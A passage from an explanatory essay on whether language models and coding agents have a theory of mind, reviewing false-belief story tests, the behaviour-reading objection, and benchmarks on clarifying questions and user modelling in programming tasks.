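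The role-play view fits today's coding agents less well than it fits base models. Shanahan and colleagues say it is unclear how well the metaphor applies after reinforcement learning, which is used heavily to train coding agents. They also note that a model could commit to an object in twenty questions by recording it in a hidden monologue. A coding agent can do the same by writing in its notes that Dana doesn't know about the change. The difference between playing an engineer and being one also matters less when a system can act, since the conversion disappears from Dana's file either way. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) suggests that a longer lifetime and a persistent memory might narrow the gap between role-play and authenticity for needs, desires and selfhood. An agent that remembers Dana from one month to the next has both features to a small degree.

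### Models of the people who write

The argument that Andreas illustrated with his toy encyclopedia would explain why a system that merely predicts text might come to model Dana in the first place. In its general form, an author has beliefs B and desires D, which lead to an intention I to communicate something, which leads to an utterance U. The training text contains only the utterances. A language model therefore learns a smoothed version of

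p(U) = Σ p(U | I) p(I | B, D) p(B, D),

where the sum covers all the beliefs, desires and intentions an author might have. His argument is then:

1. What people write depends on beliefs and desires that the text often doesn't state.
2. A model can predict the text better if it infers them from what the author has written so far.
3. Training favours better prediction.
4. So trained models can be expected sometimes to represent, partially and approximately, what an author believes and wants, and these representations should affect what they write.

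Andreas extends this to people mentioned in the text. A model reading Dana's display code could predict her next line better if it represented her belief that the function returns UTC. This makes the model more likely to learn that representation but doesn't guarantee it, because training doesn't always find the best way to predict. Andreas warns that models often learn such hidden variables incorrectly.

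His evidence from real models is suggestive. He gave a version of GPT-3 a story in which someone drops a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When Pat was a physicist in the story, the model had Pat predict that both would fall at the same rate. When Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model had Pat predict that the ball would land first, and added that this was incorrect. The model separated Pat's belief from the facts, but this misconception is so common in print that the model may have reproduced it without inferring anything about Pat.

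Andreas also cites a study by Li and colleagues of language models reading text adventures and simple laboratory procedures. Probes recovered the state of objects in the text with up to 97% accuracy. When the researchers edited the models' representation of a beaker to mark it as empty, the models never produced an instruction to pour it out. Andreas treats such representations as beliefs, but the edit changed how the models represented the beaker, not how they represented anyone's mistaken belief about it.

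A model can also work out Dana's misconception without helping her. A pure text predictor that had worked it out might continue her code with another unnecessary offset. What a model writes depends on the author its prompt suggests. In research that Andreas describes, models gave truthful answers to misleading questions about 38% of the time with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and less than 20% after a prompt full of conspiracy theories. To warn Dana, a model has to write as a helpful engineer while keeping track of her belief, which the engineer doesn't share.

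### The behaviour-reading objection

An objection from animal research threatens any claim that a system attributes beliefs. Hare and colleagues found that a low-ranking chimpanzee was more likely to approach hidden food if a dominant rival hadn't seen where it was. This looks like reasoning about what the rival can see. The psychologists Penn and Povinelli replied that the chimpanzee could have used an observable fact instead, such as whether a straight line ran from the rival's open eyes to the food. They complained that researchers had failed to specify what "unique causal work" a theory of mind was doing. Borg (2018), in *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding*, sets out the argument roughly like this:

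1. Anyone who infers a mental state has only behaviour and surroundings to go on.
2. So a rule that leads directly from behaviour and surroundings to a prediction could explain the same success.
3. If a simpler explanation is available, researchers should prefer it.
4. So they should treat the animal as a behaviour-reader.

The coding agent's rule could be to describe a change to anyone whose code calls the changed function, unless the log shows that they have opened the new version. This rule refers only to log entries. An agent following it would even pass the test of varying what Dana has seen, because the log would also record her approval of the change.

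Researchers have tried to design tests that such rules can't pass. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports that dogs don't use what they have learned about an unfamiliar barrier to infer what others can see. A comparable test for a coding agent could use a made-up message channel called Heron. The agent discovers while working that posts on Heron arrive blank, and then finds that Ravi announced his change there. If it concludes that Dana still doesn't know about the change, it can't be using a rule about Heron from its training data. A sceptic could say that it has a more general rule about failed messages, but such rules look more like a theory of what people know as they become more general.

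The objection may also apply too broadly. Borg notes that it covers infants, who can't tell anyone what they are thinking. Povinelli doesn't take it this far, but it could also cover adults whenever they don't say they are thinking about someone's mind, so that a human reviewer who silently noticed Dana's mistake would count as a mere behaviour-reader.

Borg argues that behaviour-reading can't generally explain how people understand each other. If a hungry person leaves her food, an observer can't tell which behavioural rule this supports without considering whether she likes it. People also use what they know about someone's beliefs to make predictions in new situations. If Karthik has just learned that sugared water is best after exercise, a friend can predict that he will take his glass to the sugar before drinking, even if the friend has never seen him do it. Behaviour-reading isn't clearly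 simpler either, since it needs a separate rule for each pattern of behaviour, while a single principle about beliefs and desires covers many.

These replies are persuasive about people, but some are weaker when applied to language models. A person has to sort situations for herself, but a model learns from text whose human authors have already sorted them by writing that someone "forgot" or "had no idea". A network with billions of weights can also store many separate rules. Adults can confirm that they think about other people's beliefs, but a model trained on their writing could produce the same statement whether or not it was true.

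Access to a model's internals helps more, because researchers no longer have to choose between explanations by simplicity alone. *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* describes Whiten's idea of an intervening variable as the closest thing to a way of settling the dispute. On this view, a mind-reader combines many cues into one intermediate state, which then guides many responses. With five cues and four responses, this takes nine links instead of the twenty needed to connect each cue directly to each response. In the coding agent, researchers could check whether the same activation pattern occurs when Dana has been on leave, when she missed the meeting and when she quotes the old documentation. They could then test whether that pattern affects both the warning and the choice of files to check.

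A sceptic could still say that the pattern stands for something observable, such as Dana not having opened the new version. Researchers could test this with two cases. In the first, she opens the new version but misreads it, and so still believes the function returns UTC. In the second, she never opens it but has no such belief, because she copied the conversion from elsewhere without understanding it. A pattern that occurs only in the first case tracks her belief rather than whether she opened the new version. The sceptic could always propose a more complicated observable property. But if a pattern tracked Dana's belief through many such cases, and affected the agent's behaviour accordingly, it would be reasonable to say that it represented her belief.

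Examining a system's internals can therefore answer the objection for that system and a particular kind of belief, though not always easily. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that researchers bring their own concepts to a network. If an agent categorizes programmers' knowledge in ways that people have no words for, a probe for "believes the function returns UTC" may find nothing useful. Interpretability also depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn, and it studies the model rather than the whole coding agent. If the agent has written in its notes that Dana expects UTC, deleting that line may be a better experiment than changing activations.

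### Theory of mind without a mind

A system could have a theory of mind without having a mind of its own or being conscious. Having a mind, in a modest sense, means having one's own beliefs and wants, and being conscious means having experiences, whereas a theory of mind concerns the mental states of others. Conversely, a chimpanzee that reads only others' behaviour has beliefs and wants, and probably experiences, but never thinks about anyone else's.

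A program in memo, the language with the `thinks` statement, is an example of the less familiar direction. It can represent a false belief and predict what follows from it, but nobody supposes that the program wants or feels anything. Andreas says that his toy network can imitate individual authors but is clearly not, as a whole, an agent with something to communicate, because its beliefs change from one article to the next. To predict Dana's next mistake, a system needs information about her and a way to use that information, but it doesn't obviously need to care whether she makes the mistake.

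The positions differ on how complete this separation can be. For Dennett, an agent that attributes a belief to Dana has a belief of its own in doing so, and therefore has at least some of the makings of a mind. Grzankowski, too, sees the very beginnings of a mind in learned states that guide behaviour because of what they represent. Shanahan and colleagues accept that the character can have beliefs but say there is "no-one at home" behind it.

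None of these arguments makes consciousness a condition for theory of mind. Borg points out that even people often attribute mental states quickly and automatically, as when a grimace makes it obvious that Jill doesn't like beetroot. Someone could still insist that only a conscious being can really understand another person. This strong version of the understanding claim would need its own argument linking understanding to experience. Evidence that an agent tracks Dana's beliefs accurately wouldn't show whether the claim is true.

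## Tests with stories about false beliefs

Most behavioural evidence about theory of mind in language models comes from short stories like Maxi's. According to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers usually rely on two tests. The Sally-Anne test is Maxi's story with a marble in place of the chocolate. In the Smarties test, a child finds that a sweet box contains something else, such as pencils, and then says what a newcomer would expect to find in it. None of the studies in this section tested models on code, but many of the models were general-purpose ones that could also write programs.

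### One story and its controls

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) tested 11 language models on 40 tasks, half of each kind. In one task, Sam sees a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" for the first time and reads the label without looking inside.

The model then completes two sentences, each in a fresh session so that one answer can't influence the other. In the first, Sam opens the bag and sees that it is full of something. In the second, she phones a friend to say that she has just found a bag full of something. The correct missing words are "popcorn" and "chocolate". The first sentence tests whether the model has followed the story, and the second tests whether it predicts Sam's mistake. The story mentions both snacks equally often, so the model can't find the answers by counting words. GPT-4 completed both sentences correctly in all 1,000 attempts.

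A model could get this right with a crude rule, such as repeating the label whenever a sentence is about what Sam thinks. Kosinski therefore added true-belief controls, nearly identical stories in which Sam has no reason to be wrong. In one, she looks inside the bag before she reads the label. The crude rule still produces "chocolate", but the right answer is now "popcorn", which GPT-4 gave 88.5% of the time. In another, a cousin tells Sam to ignore the label, and she believes the cousin. In a third, the label is correct. GPT-4 was right more than 99% of the time on each of these last two stories.

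Kosinski also swapped popcorn and chocolate in all four stories. That made eight stories, each with two sentences to complete, and a model solved the task only if it got all 16 right. A model guessing between the two words would do this about once in 65,000 tries.

He also fed GPT-4 the original story one sentence at a time. After the opening sentence, which says only that the bag is full of popcorn, GPT-4 predicted that Sam would tell her friend about popcorn. Its prediction moved towards "chocolate" when the story mentioned the label, and settled there once the story made clear that she doesn't look inside. A model that only recognised a familiar type of story might also change its answer along the way, but GPT-4's answer changed when Sam's own evidence did.

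### The claim that the ability had emerged

Kosinski, a computational psychologist at Stanford, first tried 20 Smarties-style stories on early versions of GPT, which did badly. He tried again in January 2023. "Suddenly, the model started getting all of those tasks right," he told Gilson (2023), in *Are A.I. Text Generators Thinking Like Humans*. *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, the working paper that followed, reported that a GPT-3 model from January 2022 solved 70% of the tasks, about as many as a six-year-old. His explanation resembled Andreas's argument about authors. Nobody had built the ability in, he suggested, but tracking characters' mistaken beliefs would help a model predict text.

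Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, AI researchers at New York University, suggested that GPT had been trained on articles about these tests and might have memorised the answers. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) made small changes to two of Kosinski's stories and gave the altered versions to GPT-3.5, the best model in the working paper. After each change, a reader who understands minds should no longer expect the character to make the original mistake.

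When the bag was made of transparent plastic, GPT-3.5 still put a 95% probability on Sam believing it held chocolate. When Sam couldn't read, the figure was 98%. It was 87% even when she had filled the bag with popcorn and written the false label herself. In the other story, John leaves a cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box. Ullman asked where Mark thinks the cat is, and GPT-3.5 put 99% on the basket, although Mark had moved the cat himself.

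Kosinski revised his stories and added the true-belief controls after criticism of this kind. The score of one late version of GPT-3 fell from 90% to 60% with the revised stories, and to 20% with the controls. Most of its earlier success had therefore come from something that failed when the character's belief was true. GPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 75%. It solved 90% of the Smarties tasks but 60% of the Sally-Anne ones.

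Kosinski compares GPT-4's 75% with the average for six-year-olds in earlier studies. The comparison is rough. GPT-4 had to get 16 answers right to earn a point and the children didn't, so its score looks worse than it would under their rules. But GPT-4 was probably trained on psychology literature, which may have given it an advantage over the children.

The journal version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), makes the milder claim that a "ToM-like ability" may have emerged as an unintended by-product of better language skills.

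Kosinski and Ullman also disagree about how much a failure should count. Kosinski objects that Ullman altered two tasks out of 40, and that a few failures no more prove a lack of theory of mind than a flock of white swans proves that there are no black ones. Ullman had anticipated this objection by imagining a machine that answers 100 easy multiplication questions correctly and then gets 213 × 261 completely wrong. Its average score would be over 99%, but the one failure suggests that it memorised answers without learning to multiply.

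Ullman's analogy is the better guide to whether a model has a general method, which is what people usually want to know. But it works only if the altered question requires no new ability. Multiplying larger numbers takes more of the same skill, whereas a question about a transparent bag also requires knowledge of plastic and light. Kosinski suggests that the model may not have understood what transparency means.

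### Why the transparent container is hard

*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, by Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, tested this suggestion with 14 stories in which Anna reads the label on a transparent container. The researchers ran each story 20 times, and GPT-4 named the real contents in only about 20% of runs, far worse than guessing. They then spelled out one missing step at a time to see whether the score rose.

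GPT-4 still scored 20% when the story made the transparency clearer, either by using "see-through" instead of "transparent" or by adding that anyone could see inside. Adding that Anna looks at the container raised the score to 40%, and adding that she also recognises what is inside raised it to 90%. The score was only 27% when she instead recognises what the label says, so the improvement didn't come just from a longer story or from the word "recognises".

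GPT-4 apparently failed to infer that a person who looks at a clear container knows what it holds. Pi and colleagues describe this as a failure of common sense. It is also a failure of theory of mind, since working out what people know from what they can see is a large part of what the test is supposed to measure. The extra sentence comes close to stating what Anna believes, so the experiment counts against Kosinski's excuse, at least for this model. But it also counts against the idea that GPT-4 had only memorised a plot, because GPT-4 usually abandoned the familiar ending once the story supplied the missing step.

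### What people do on the same tests

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave versions of Ullman's altered stories to 757 people, and people failed half of them. The GPT models did poorly too. Ullman had assumed that such changes wouldn't matter to anyone with a theory of mind. If the changes cause ordinary adults to fail, a model's failure on the same stories can't show that it lacks a theory of mind.

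This reply is fair, but it doesn't show that people and models are alike. Each participant answered a single question online, and some may have skimmed a story they thought they recognised. A model might make the same error for another reason. Strachan and colleagues say they can't tell whether people and models followed a familiar script or overlooked the physics.

The main comparison used five tests. Each model took each test in 15 separate chats, and about 50 people took each test. On ordinary false-belief stories, people and models all scored near the maximum, even the weakest model reported, so these stories couldn't separate good models from bad ones. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony and hints, and at explaining stories in which characters don't mean what they literally say.

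The fifth test, on faux pas, produced two misleading scores. In one story, Lisa calls her friend Jill's curtains horrible, not realising that Jill has just bought them. Test-takers must say whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. GPT-4 usually answered that the story didn't make this clear, which counts as wrong, and it scored well below people. LLaMA2-70B, a model from Meta that was otherwise the worst of the three, scored higher than people.

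Strachan and colleagues then asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or that she didn't. GPT-4 now got every story right. It had been able to infer her ignorance but had not given a definite answer. LLaMA2 had succeeded because of a bias towards attributing ignorance, since the right answer in the original test is always that the speaker didn't know. The researchers wrote new versions in which the speaker probably did know, or in which the story gave no indication. People and GPT-4 adjusted their answers to all three versions, but LLaMA2 didn't distinguish between stories where the speaker probably knew and stories that gave no indication.

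Like the investigators of Clever Hans, the researchers added versions of the test in which the cue did not indicate the right answer. Without them, the faux pas test would have ranked the models in the wrong order.

### Stating a belief and using it

In the usual story test, the model has to say what a character believes. People are seldom prompted to do this in ordinary life, so *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) has three questions per story. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The first question is whether Mary is aware of the mould. The second is whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould. For the third, the model is told that she paid and has to judge whether that was reasonable.

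The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", which in older tests alert a model that beliefs matter. Language models wrote 3,600 candidate stories, and the researchers kept the 1,147 that three human checkers all accepted. They tested 21 models on these stories. The table gives the percentage of right answers for five of the models. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
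|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

GPT-5 almost always recognised that Mary didn't know about the mould, yet it often predicted that she would report it. Gu and colleagues say that people answer the three questions more consistently. OpenAI has released more capable models since GPT-5, so the gap may have narrowed, but it didn't shrink steadily across the models tested, since the older o1-preview did better than GPT-5 on both of the harder questions.

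The third column should be read with some caution, because "reasonable" is ambiguous. Someone might call it unreasonable to buy mouldy chips, meaning only that it turned out badly. The second column doesn't have this problem. GPT-4o's written reasoning about another story shows one way a model can go wrong. In that story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and her neighbour sees her with it. When asked to think step by step, GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour, "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake, would call animal control. Nothing in the story lets the neighbour suspect a snake, so GPT-4o made the same mistake that three-year-olds make about Maxi.

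The models did much better when the prompt included their own answer to the first question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67% to 97% on the second question and from 25% to 84% on the third. GPT-4o's scores rose to 83% and 42%. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state barely helped either model. So the models often had the information they needed but didn't use it unless the prompt stated it.

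Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found a similar gap in a game. They distinguish literal theory of mind, which is predicting what someone will do, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting one's own behaviour to them. They measure the second by regret, the reward a player misses by not playing the best response. Over T rounds, the average regret is

(1/T) Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ),

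where rₜ is what the player earned in round t and r*ₜ is what the best response would have earned.

In one experiment, a model played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. A win was worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the opponent always plays rock, the best response is to always play paper, which earns 1 per round. A player who mixes the three moves equally earns 0 on average and so has a regret of 1, where regret is the difference between the best possible average score and the player's own. A chat version of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights predicted 92% of its opponent's moves, but its regret was 0.86, not much better than playing at random. If it had played the move that beat its own prediction, its regret would have been 0.12.

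These models were weak even when the paper appeared, and predicting an opponent who always plays rock hardly takes a theory of mind. A simple program that kept tables of past moves and payoffs did better than any of the language models, predicting 97% of moves with a regret of 0.08. The experiment is still informative about the gap between predicting a move and acting on the prediction, which *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the "knowing-doing gap". A person who notices that her opponent always plays rock will start playing paper, so psychologists seldom need to check both abilities in people, but they do need to check both in language models. *EnactToM* (2026) extends tests of the functional kind to embodied agents.

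### Harder stories and live instructions

Other researchers have tried to use stories that make the tests harder to fake. *Explore Theory of Mind* (2024) presents a program that searches possible plots for ones that are difficult for models, then writes questions about them. Because it can keep producing new stories, a model can't have read them all beforehand. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B scored only slightly above chance on one of the newer tests, which was built to be balanced and absent from the training data. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), models such as GPT-4 can pass tests about what one person thinks another person thinks, but sometimes fail when researchers rephrase the stories.

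Models trained on the plot-searching program's stories gained up to 29 percentage points on well-known theory-of-mind tests. They might have got better at tracking beliefs, or they might only have got used to this sort of story. Ullman had declined to publish a generator of altered stories because developers could train on its output until their models passed, and nobody would know what the models had learned. One weakness the plot-searching program exposed was in keeping track of where things are, which a model needs to do before it can work out who has been misled about their location.

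*Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) replaces the story with a task in which the model acts. A simulated person walks through a grid of locked doors to reach a gem, and an agent fetches keys for her. In one scenario, she stops beside a red door and asks for the red key. The gem she is probably heading for is behind that door and then a yellow one, so a helpful agent brings both keys. Of the 20 scenarios, 12 have incomplete or ambiguous instructions.

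GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as 52 human participants when the prompt included seven worked examples. The comparison favours the models, because the people received the same information as a different version of the agent, whose prompt had only two worked examples. The test also doesn't show whether the agent could handle a false belief, because the person in the grid isn't mistaken about anything. The agent has to infer what she wants, as with the command-line calculator.

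### What changes when the subject isn't human

A language model, unlike a young child, may have been trained on descriptions of the test. A research assistant who didn't know what Kosinski hoped to find wrote the first stories for his study in August 2021. The models were trained on text collected before that September, so the text is unlikely to have included those exact stories, but it could have included hundreds like them. Kosinski doesn't see this as a problem because he thinks models acquire the ability from such stories. He also points out that a memorised ending would be wrong in the controls.

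Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, want stronger evidence and look to research on animals for ways to get it. Morgan's Canon, a long-standing rule in that field, recommends explaining an animal's behaviour by simpler mental abilities where possible. They accept that the rule may lack justification and that researchers can also overlook how much simple association achieves. They adopt the field's practice of ruling out one alternative explanation after another until different kinds of evidence agree.

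They propose two tests. The first uses problems whose whole pattern is new, because changing the names and objects in an old plot isn't enough. The second uses a transparent container, and they compare it to an experiment on whether chimpanzees can use their own experience with goggles to infer what a competitor can see. If a model still predicts a false belief when the container is transparent, they would take this as a sign that developers had trained it on such tests. GPT-4 did predict a false belief, but this result also fits Pi and colleagues' explanation. A model might fail because it had seen too many stories with misleading labels, because it doesn't connect looking with recognising, or both.

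Even a perfect score can mean something different for a machine than for a child, because the machine may not have faced the same difficulty. Strachan and colleagues argue that false-belief stories are hard mainly because people must set aside their own view to answer for the character. A language model has no body and no position in the room, so it may have nothing to set aside. In SimpleToM, however, models often let the facts of the story override what the character could know, which makes this explanation less convincing.

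Kosinski had argued that either the models have theory of mind or the tests don't measure it. Ullman thinks one can consistently accept the tests for children and remain sceptical about a machine that passes them, because he holds, like Grzankowski, that the process behind the answers matters too.

Riemer and colleagues write that AI systems over-optimise for what they were trained on in a way that is "quite alien" to how brains work. Their evidence is stronger for the fourth sense of "alien", an unfamiliar mix of strengths and failures, than for a claim about mechanisms. It would be odd for an adult to know that Mary is unaware of the mould and still expect her to report it.

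### What a story test implies for a coding agent

The three SimpleToM questions also apply to Dana's dashboard. Does she know that Ravi changed the function? Will she add the offset again when she writes the reminder e-mails? Was it reasonable of her to put the conversion in her code? If a coding agent behaves as GPT-5 did on everyday stories, it will nearly always get the first question right and often get the other two wrong. It could correctly say, when asked, that Dana doesn't know about the change, and still write its reply as though she did.

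Dana, however, only reports a display bug, and the facts about what she knows are scattered through a version history she hasn't mentioned. A story test puts the relevant facts in a few sentences, followed by the question. Passing it therefore shows that a model can draw the right conclusion from evidence about what somebody knows, but not that it would look for that evidence during a repair or act on it.

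A failure is also weak evidence about Dana's case. GPT-4 made mistakes when it had to infer that Anna recognises what she looks at, but a log may state outright that Dana approved a change. That is closer to the version of the story GPT-4 usually got right.

The effect of the reminder suggests that builders could try asking the agent, before it repairs anything, what Dana probably knows about the function. The surrounding software could ask the question and then put the agent's answer into the repair prompt. Richards and Wessel's assistant used a similar step, without a clear overall benefit. Tests set in programming work would be needed to find out whether it would help a current agent catch Dana's mistake.

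## Experiments on working out what a programmer wants

A request to a coding agent rarely contains everything the agent needs. The programmer leaves out some details because she thinks they are obvious and others because she hasn't considered them yet. As with the command-line calculator, the agent has to work out what this programmer wants, or notice that it can't and ask her.

Asking well also depends on judging what people know. A useful question is one the programmer can answer and the agent can't settle by reading the code. Mechanize's staff complain that models are bad at anticipating users. Researchers have now measured a closely related ability, usually by removing details from a request and recording what the agent does.

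### Noticing that something is missing

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) started from SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 reports of real problems in open-source Python projects. Each report comes with tests that a correct repair passes. The researchers had GPT-4o shorten every report, which removed many of the code snippets and error messages. They then gave the short version to a coding agent. GPT-4o also played the person who had filed the report. It answered the agent's questions only from the full text, and said so when the text didn't contain the answer.

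The models almost never asked questions unless the prompt mentioned them. When the researchers required the models to ask, every model fixed more of the faults, though none did as well as with the full report. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-report score, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

In another experiment, asking was optional, and the agent received either the full report or the short one. A neutral prompt said it could ask if anything was unclear, while a strong prompt said asking was critical to success. The table gives the percentage of reports each model asked about.

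| Model | Short report, neutral prompt | Full report, neutral prompt | Short report, strong prompt | Full report, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56 | 8 | 82 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19 | 0 | 90 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3 | 0 | 34 | 6 |
| Deepseek-v2 | 69 | 30 | 6 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43 | 46 | 94 | 93 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that can tell when it lacks information should ask questions about the short reports but not the full ones. With the strong prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 mostly did this. Llama asked about nearly everything. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it repairs code about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.

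Even Claude Sonnet 4 could have got its result without considering the person who filed the report. The short reports usually lacked code and error messages, so a model that simply asked questions whenever these were missing would also score well. The content of the questions is better evidence of whether a model considers that person. Vijayvargiya and colleagues read the conversations and found that the Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked how the software should behave, which someone who reports a fault is likely to know. Deepseek-v2 often asked about implementation details that its user couldn't supply. Claude Haiku asked three questions from a fixed template, whatever the report was about.

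An agent can also be right about what a person wants without inferring it from anything she says. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes filled in missing details correctly from what it already knew, which Vijayvargiya and colleagues think may have inflated its score. The reports come from public projects, so a model may have learned in training what the maintainers eventually did.

### From a correct answer to a working program

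*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 100 tasks based on freelance jobs on Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request for new software and questions a simulated client, played by GPT-5.6 Luna, which has the complete requirements. When the agent decides it has asked enough, the researchers copy the conversation into two separate runs. In one, the agent writes the software and acceptance tests check it. In the other, it answers about five questions on what the client wants. Because the runs are separate, these questions can't reveal requirements to the agent writing the code.

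GPT-6 Astra did best, writing software that passed every test on 67% of the tasks and scoring 87.5% on the questions. Li and colleagues also varied how much information the agent received. When GPT-5.6 Luna was the coding agent, it completed 6% of the tasks without talking to the client, 49% after a conversation, and 75% with all the requirements from the start. Missing information therefore caused most of its failures without a conversation, and its questions closed 62% of the gap between 6% and 75%. But the instructions told the agents to clarify important details, so the result doesn't show whether they would have asked without being told to. *ClarEval* (2026) has the same limitation, since its prompt tells the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous.

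Each model failed to implement 6.1% to 7.8% of the requirements even though it had explained them correctly. This looks like the gap in the story tests between stating a belief and using it, although some of these failures may be ordinary programming errors. When questioned about requirements that the request left out but the client then fully explained, the models still got 2.8% to 6.4% wrong.

### A partner agent that models the user

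In both of these experiments, the agent has never worked with the user before. But many programmers use the same agent every day, and what they want today may depend on something they said last month. If a user asks for a web scraper, for example, the only sign of which software library she prefers may be in an earlier session. For *ToM-SWE*, Xuhui Zhou and colleagues built a system that keeps track of such information by pairing an ordinary coding agent with a second agent that only models the user.

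The coding agent has two extra tools. It decides when to call `consult_tom`, which sends the partner a question and the session so far. The partner replies with suggestions about what the user probably wants. After the session, the coding agent calls `update_memory`, and the partner revises its records.

The partner stores past sessions in full, an analysis of each session that covers the user's intentions, emotions and preferences, and one overall profile of the user. A sample profile describes a senior backend developer who likes concise replies, wants questions at the start and writes tests first. During a consultation, the partner always has the profile available, and by default it can take up to three steps to search the older records before making suggestions.

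Zhou and colleagues tested the system on the ambiguous version of SWE-bench and on a new "stateful" version, in which the user has a history. They collected 453 real coding sessions, with the developers' consent, and derived 15 developer profiles from them. Each profile came with 20 past sessions from one developer, whose messages GPT-5 had adjusted to fit the profile. They then paired the profiles with the 500 SWE-bench problems. GPT-5 played each user according to the profile, and some were difficult. One usually answered only the first of several questions and ignored any question asked after the work had begun.

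With Claude Sonnet 4 as the coding agent, the partner raised the share of problems solved from 51.9% to 63.4% on the ambiguous benchmark and from 18.1% to 59.7% on the stateful one. The paper's introduction gives 13.5% and 57.4% for the stateful benchmark, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gain is over 40 percentage points either way.

### How much of the gain is theory of mind?

The partner adds information from past sessions, a second model's work on the problem, and instructions to think about the user's state of mind. Any of these could help on its own.

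Zhou and colleagues also tested a coding agent that had no partner and searched the records of old sessions itself. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the success rate fell from 18.7% to 14.4%, so access to the records wasn't enough. They conclude that reasoning about the user is essential, but the result could also mean that an agent needs a partner to process the records for it. A fairer comparison, which none of their baselines makes, would keep the same partner and records but tell the partner to summarise the user's working habits without considering her mind.

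Even a weak partner roughly doubled the coding agent's success rate. With GPT-5 nano, a very small model, as the partner, the rate was 38.0% on a sample of 100 problems, at a cost of two cents per session. So part of the gain probably doesn't depend on sophisticated reasoning.

The stateful benchmark uses the original SWE-bench tests, which check only whether the fault is gone. Knowing most of the user's coding preferences, such as how she likes branches named, would therefore do little to raise the score, but knowing how to get answers from her could raise it a lot. Without a partner, the coding agent solved 51.9% of the problems on the ambiguous benchmark but only 18.1% on the stateful one, though the underlying faults were the same. The stateful requests may have been vaguer, but users who ignore most questions must also have made the details harder to obtain. Much of the partner's contribution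 may therefore have been to warn the coding agent to ask its most important question first. This reading is plausible but unconfirmed, because Zhou and colleagues don't break down the gain in this way. If it is right, much of what the partner learned was a regularity in the user's behaviour, which it could use without representing anything she believes.

The ambiguous benchmark has no past sessions, so memory can't explain the gain of 11.5 points there. That makes the gain better evidence that reasoning about the user helps. But a second model that reads the request may also help by noticing a technical point the first one missed.

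*Mind Modeling* (2026) distinguishes user profiling, which infers preferences and traits from past behaviour, from modelling that uses behaviour as evidence for revisable guesses about what someone believes, knows, intends and feels. The partner does some of both, because it records intentions and emotions as well as preferences. But the sample records, which have an obvious place for "prefers TypeScript", have no entry for what the user believes about the code, such as "thinks the function returns UTC".

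### What "useful 86% of the time" means

Zhou and colleagues also gave the system to 17 professional developers, who used it for three weeks on their own work. In 209 sessions, the partner made 174 suggestions. The developers accepted 74.1% of them unchanged and another 12.1% with changes, for the total of 86% reported in the paper's abstract.

The study had no control group, and the researchers make no broad claims about productivity. Many developers would accept some of the suggestions from anyone, such as adding tests for a new function or keeping edits minimal. One participant praised the partner's memory, liking that it wrote out "rules I already have in my previous conversations". To find out whether the personal model mattered, researchers could secretly mix in suggestions based on another developer's profile and compare how often people accepted each kind.

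On the stateful benchmark, the simulated users often gave the system a high rating even though it had failed to fix the fault. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the code, this happened in 21.5% of cases with the partner and 8.8% without it. Zhou and colleagues read 44 of the cases with the partner and found that the users were rewarding a systematic investigation or clear communication, so a system that models its user well may get a higher rating than its code deserves.

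### Two assistants that explain code

The 2024 trial of Richards and Wessel's code-explanation assistant came closer to isolating reasoning about minds than the tests of the partner agent did. Both versions used the same model and received the same code and conversation, but only one had the extra prompts about the user's state of mind. Neither memory nor additional information could therefore explain a difference between them.

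The trial found no clear benefit overall from the extra prompts. Participants who asked only open questions benefited, but the other six, who sometimes asked the assistant to confirm a guess about the code, tended to score lower with the extra prompts. That negative effect narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants asked the version with the extra prompts slightly fewer follow-up questions, in 11% of messages compared with 15%. Richards and Wessel take this, along with the participants' comments, as a sign that this version had recognised what people wanted. The drop is weak evidence by itself, because people also stop asking when an answer is unhelpful.

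In *TARS*, Todisco, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) built a later assistant that explains code inside the programmer's editor. They describe it as a theory-of-mind agent, but the user tells it her expertise, role and preferred style in a questionnaire. The software puts her answers into the prompt and doesn't infer her state of mind from her behaviour.

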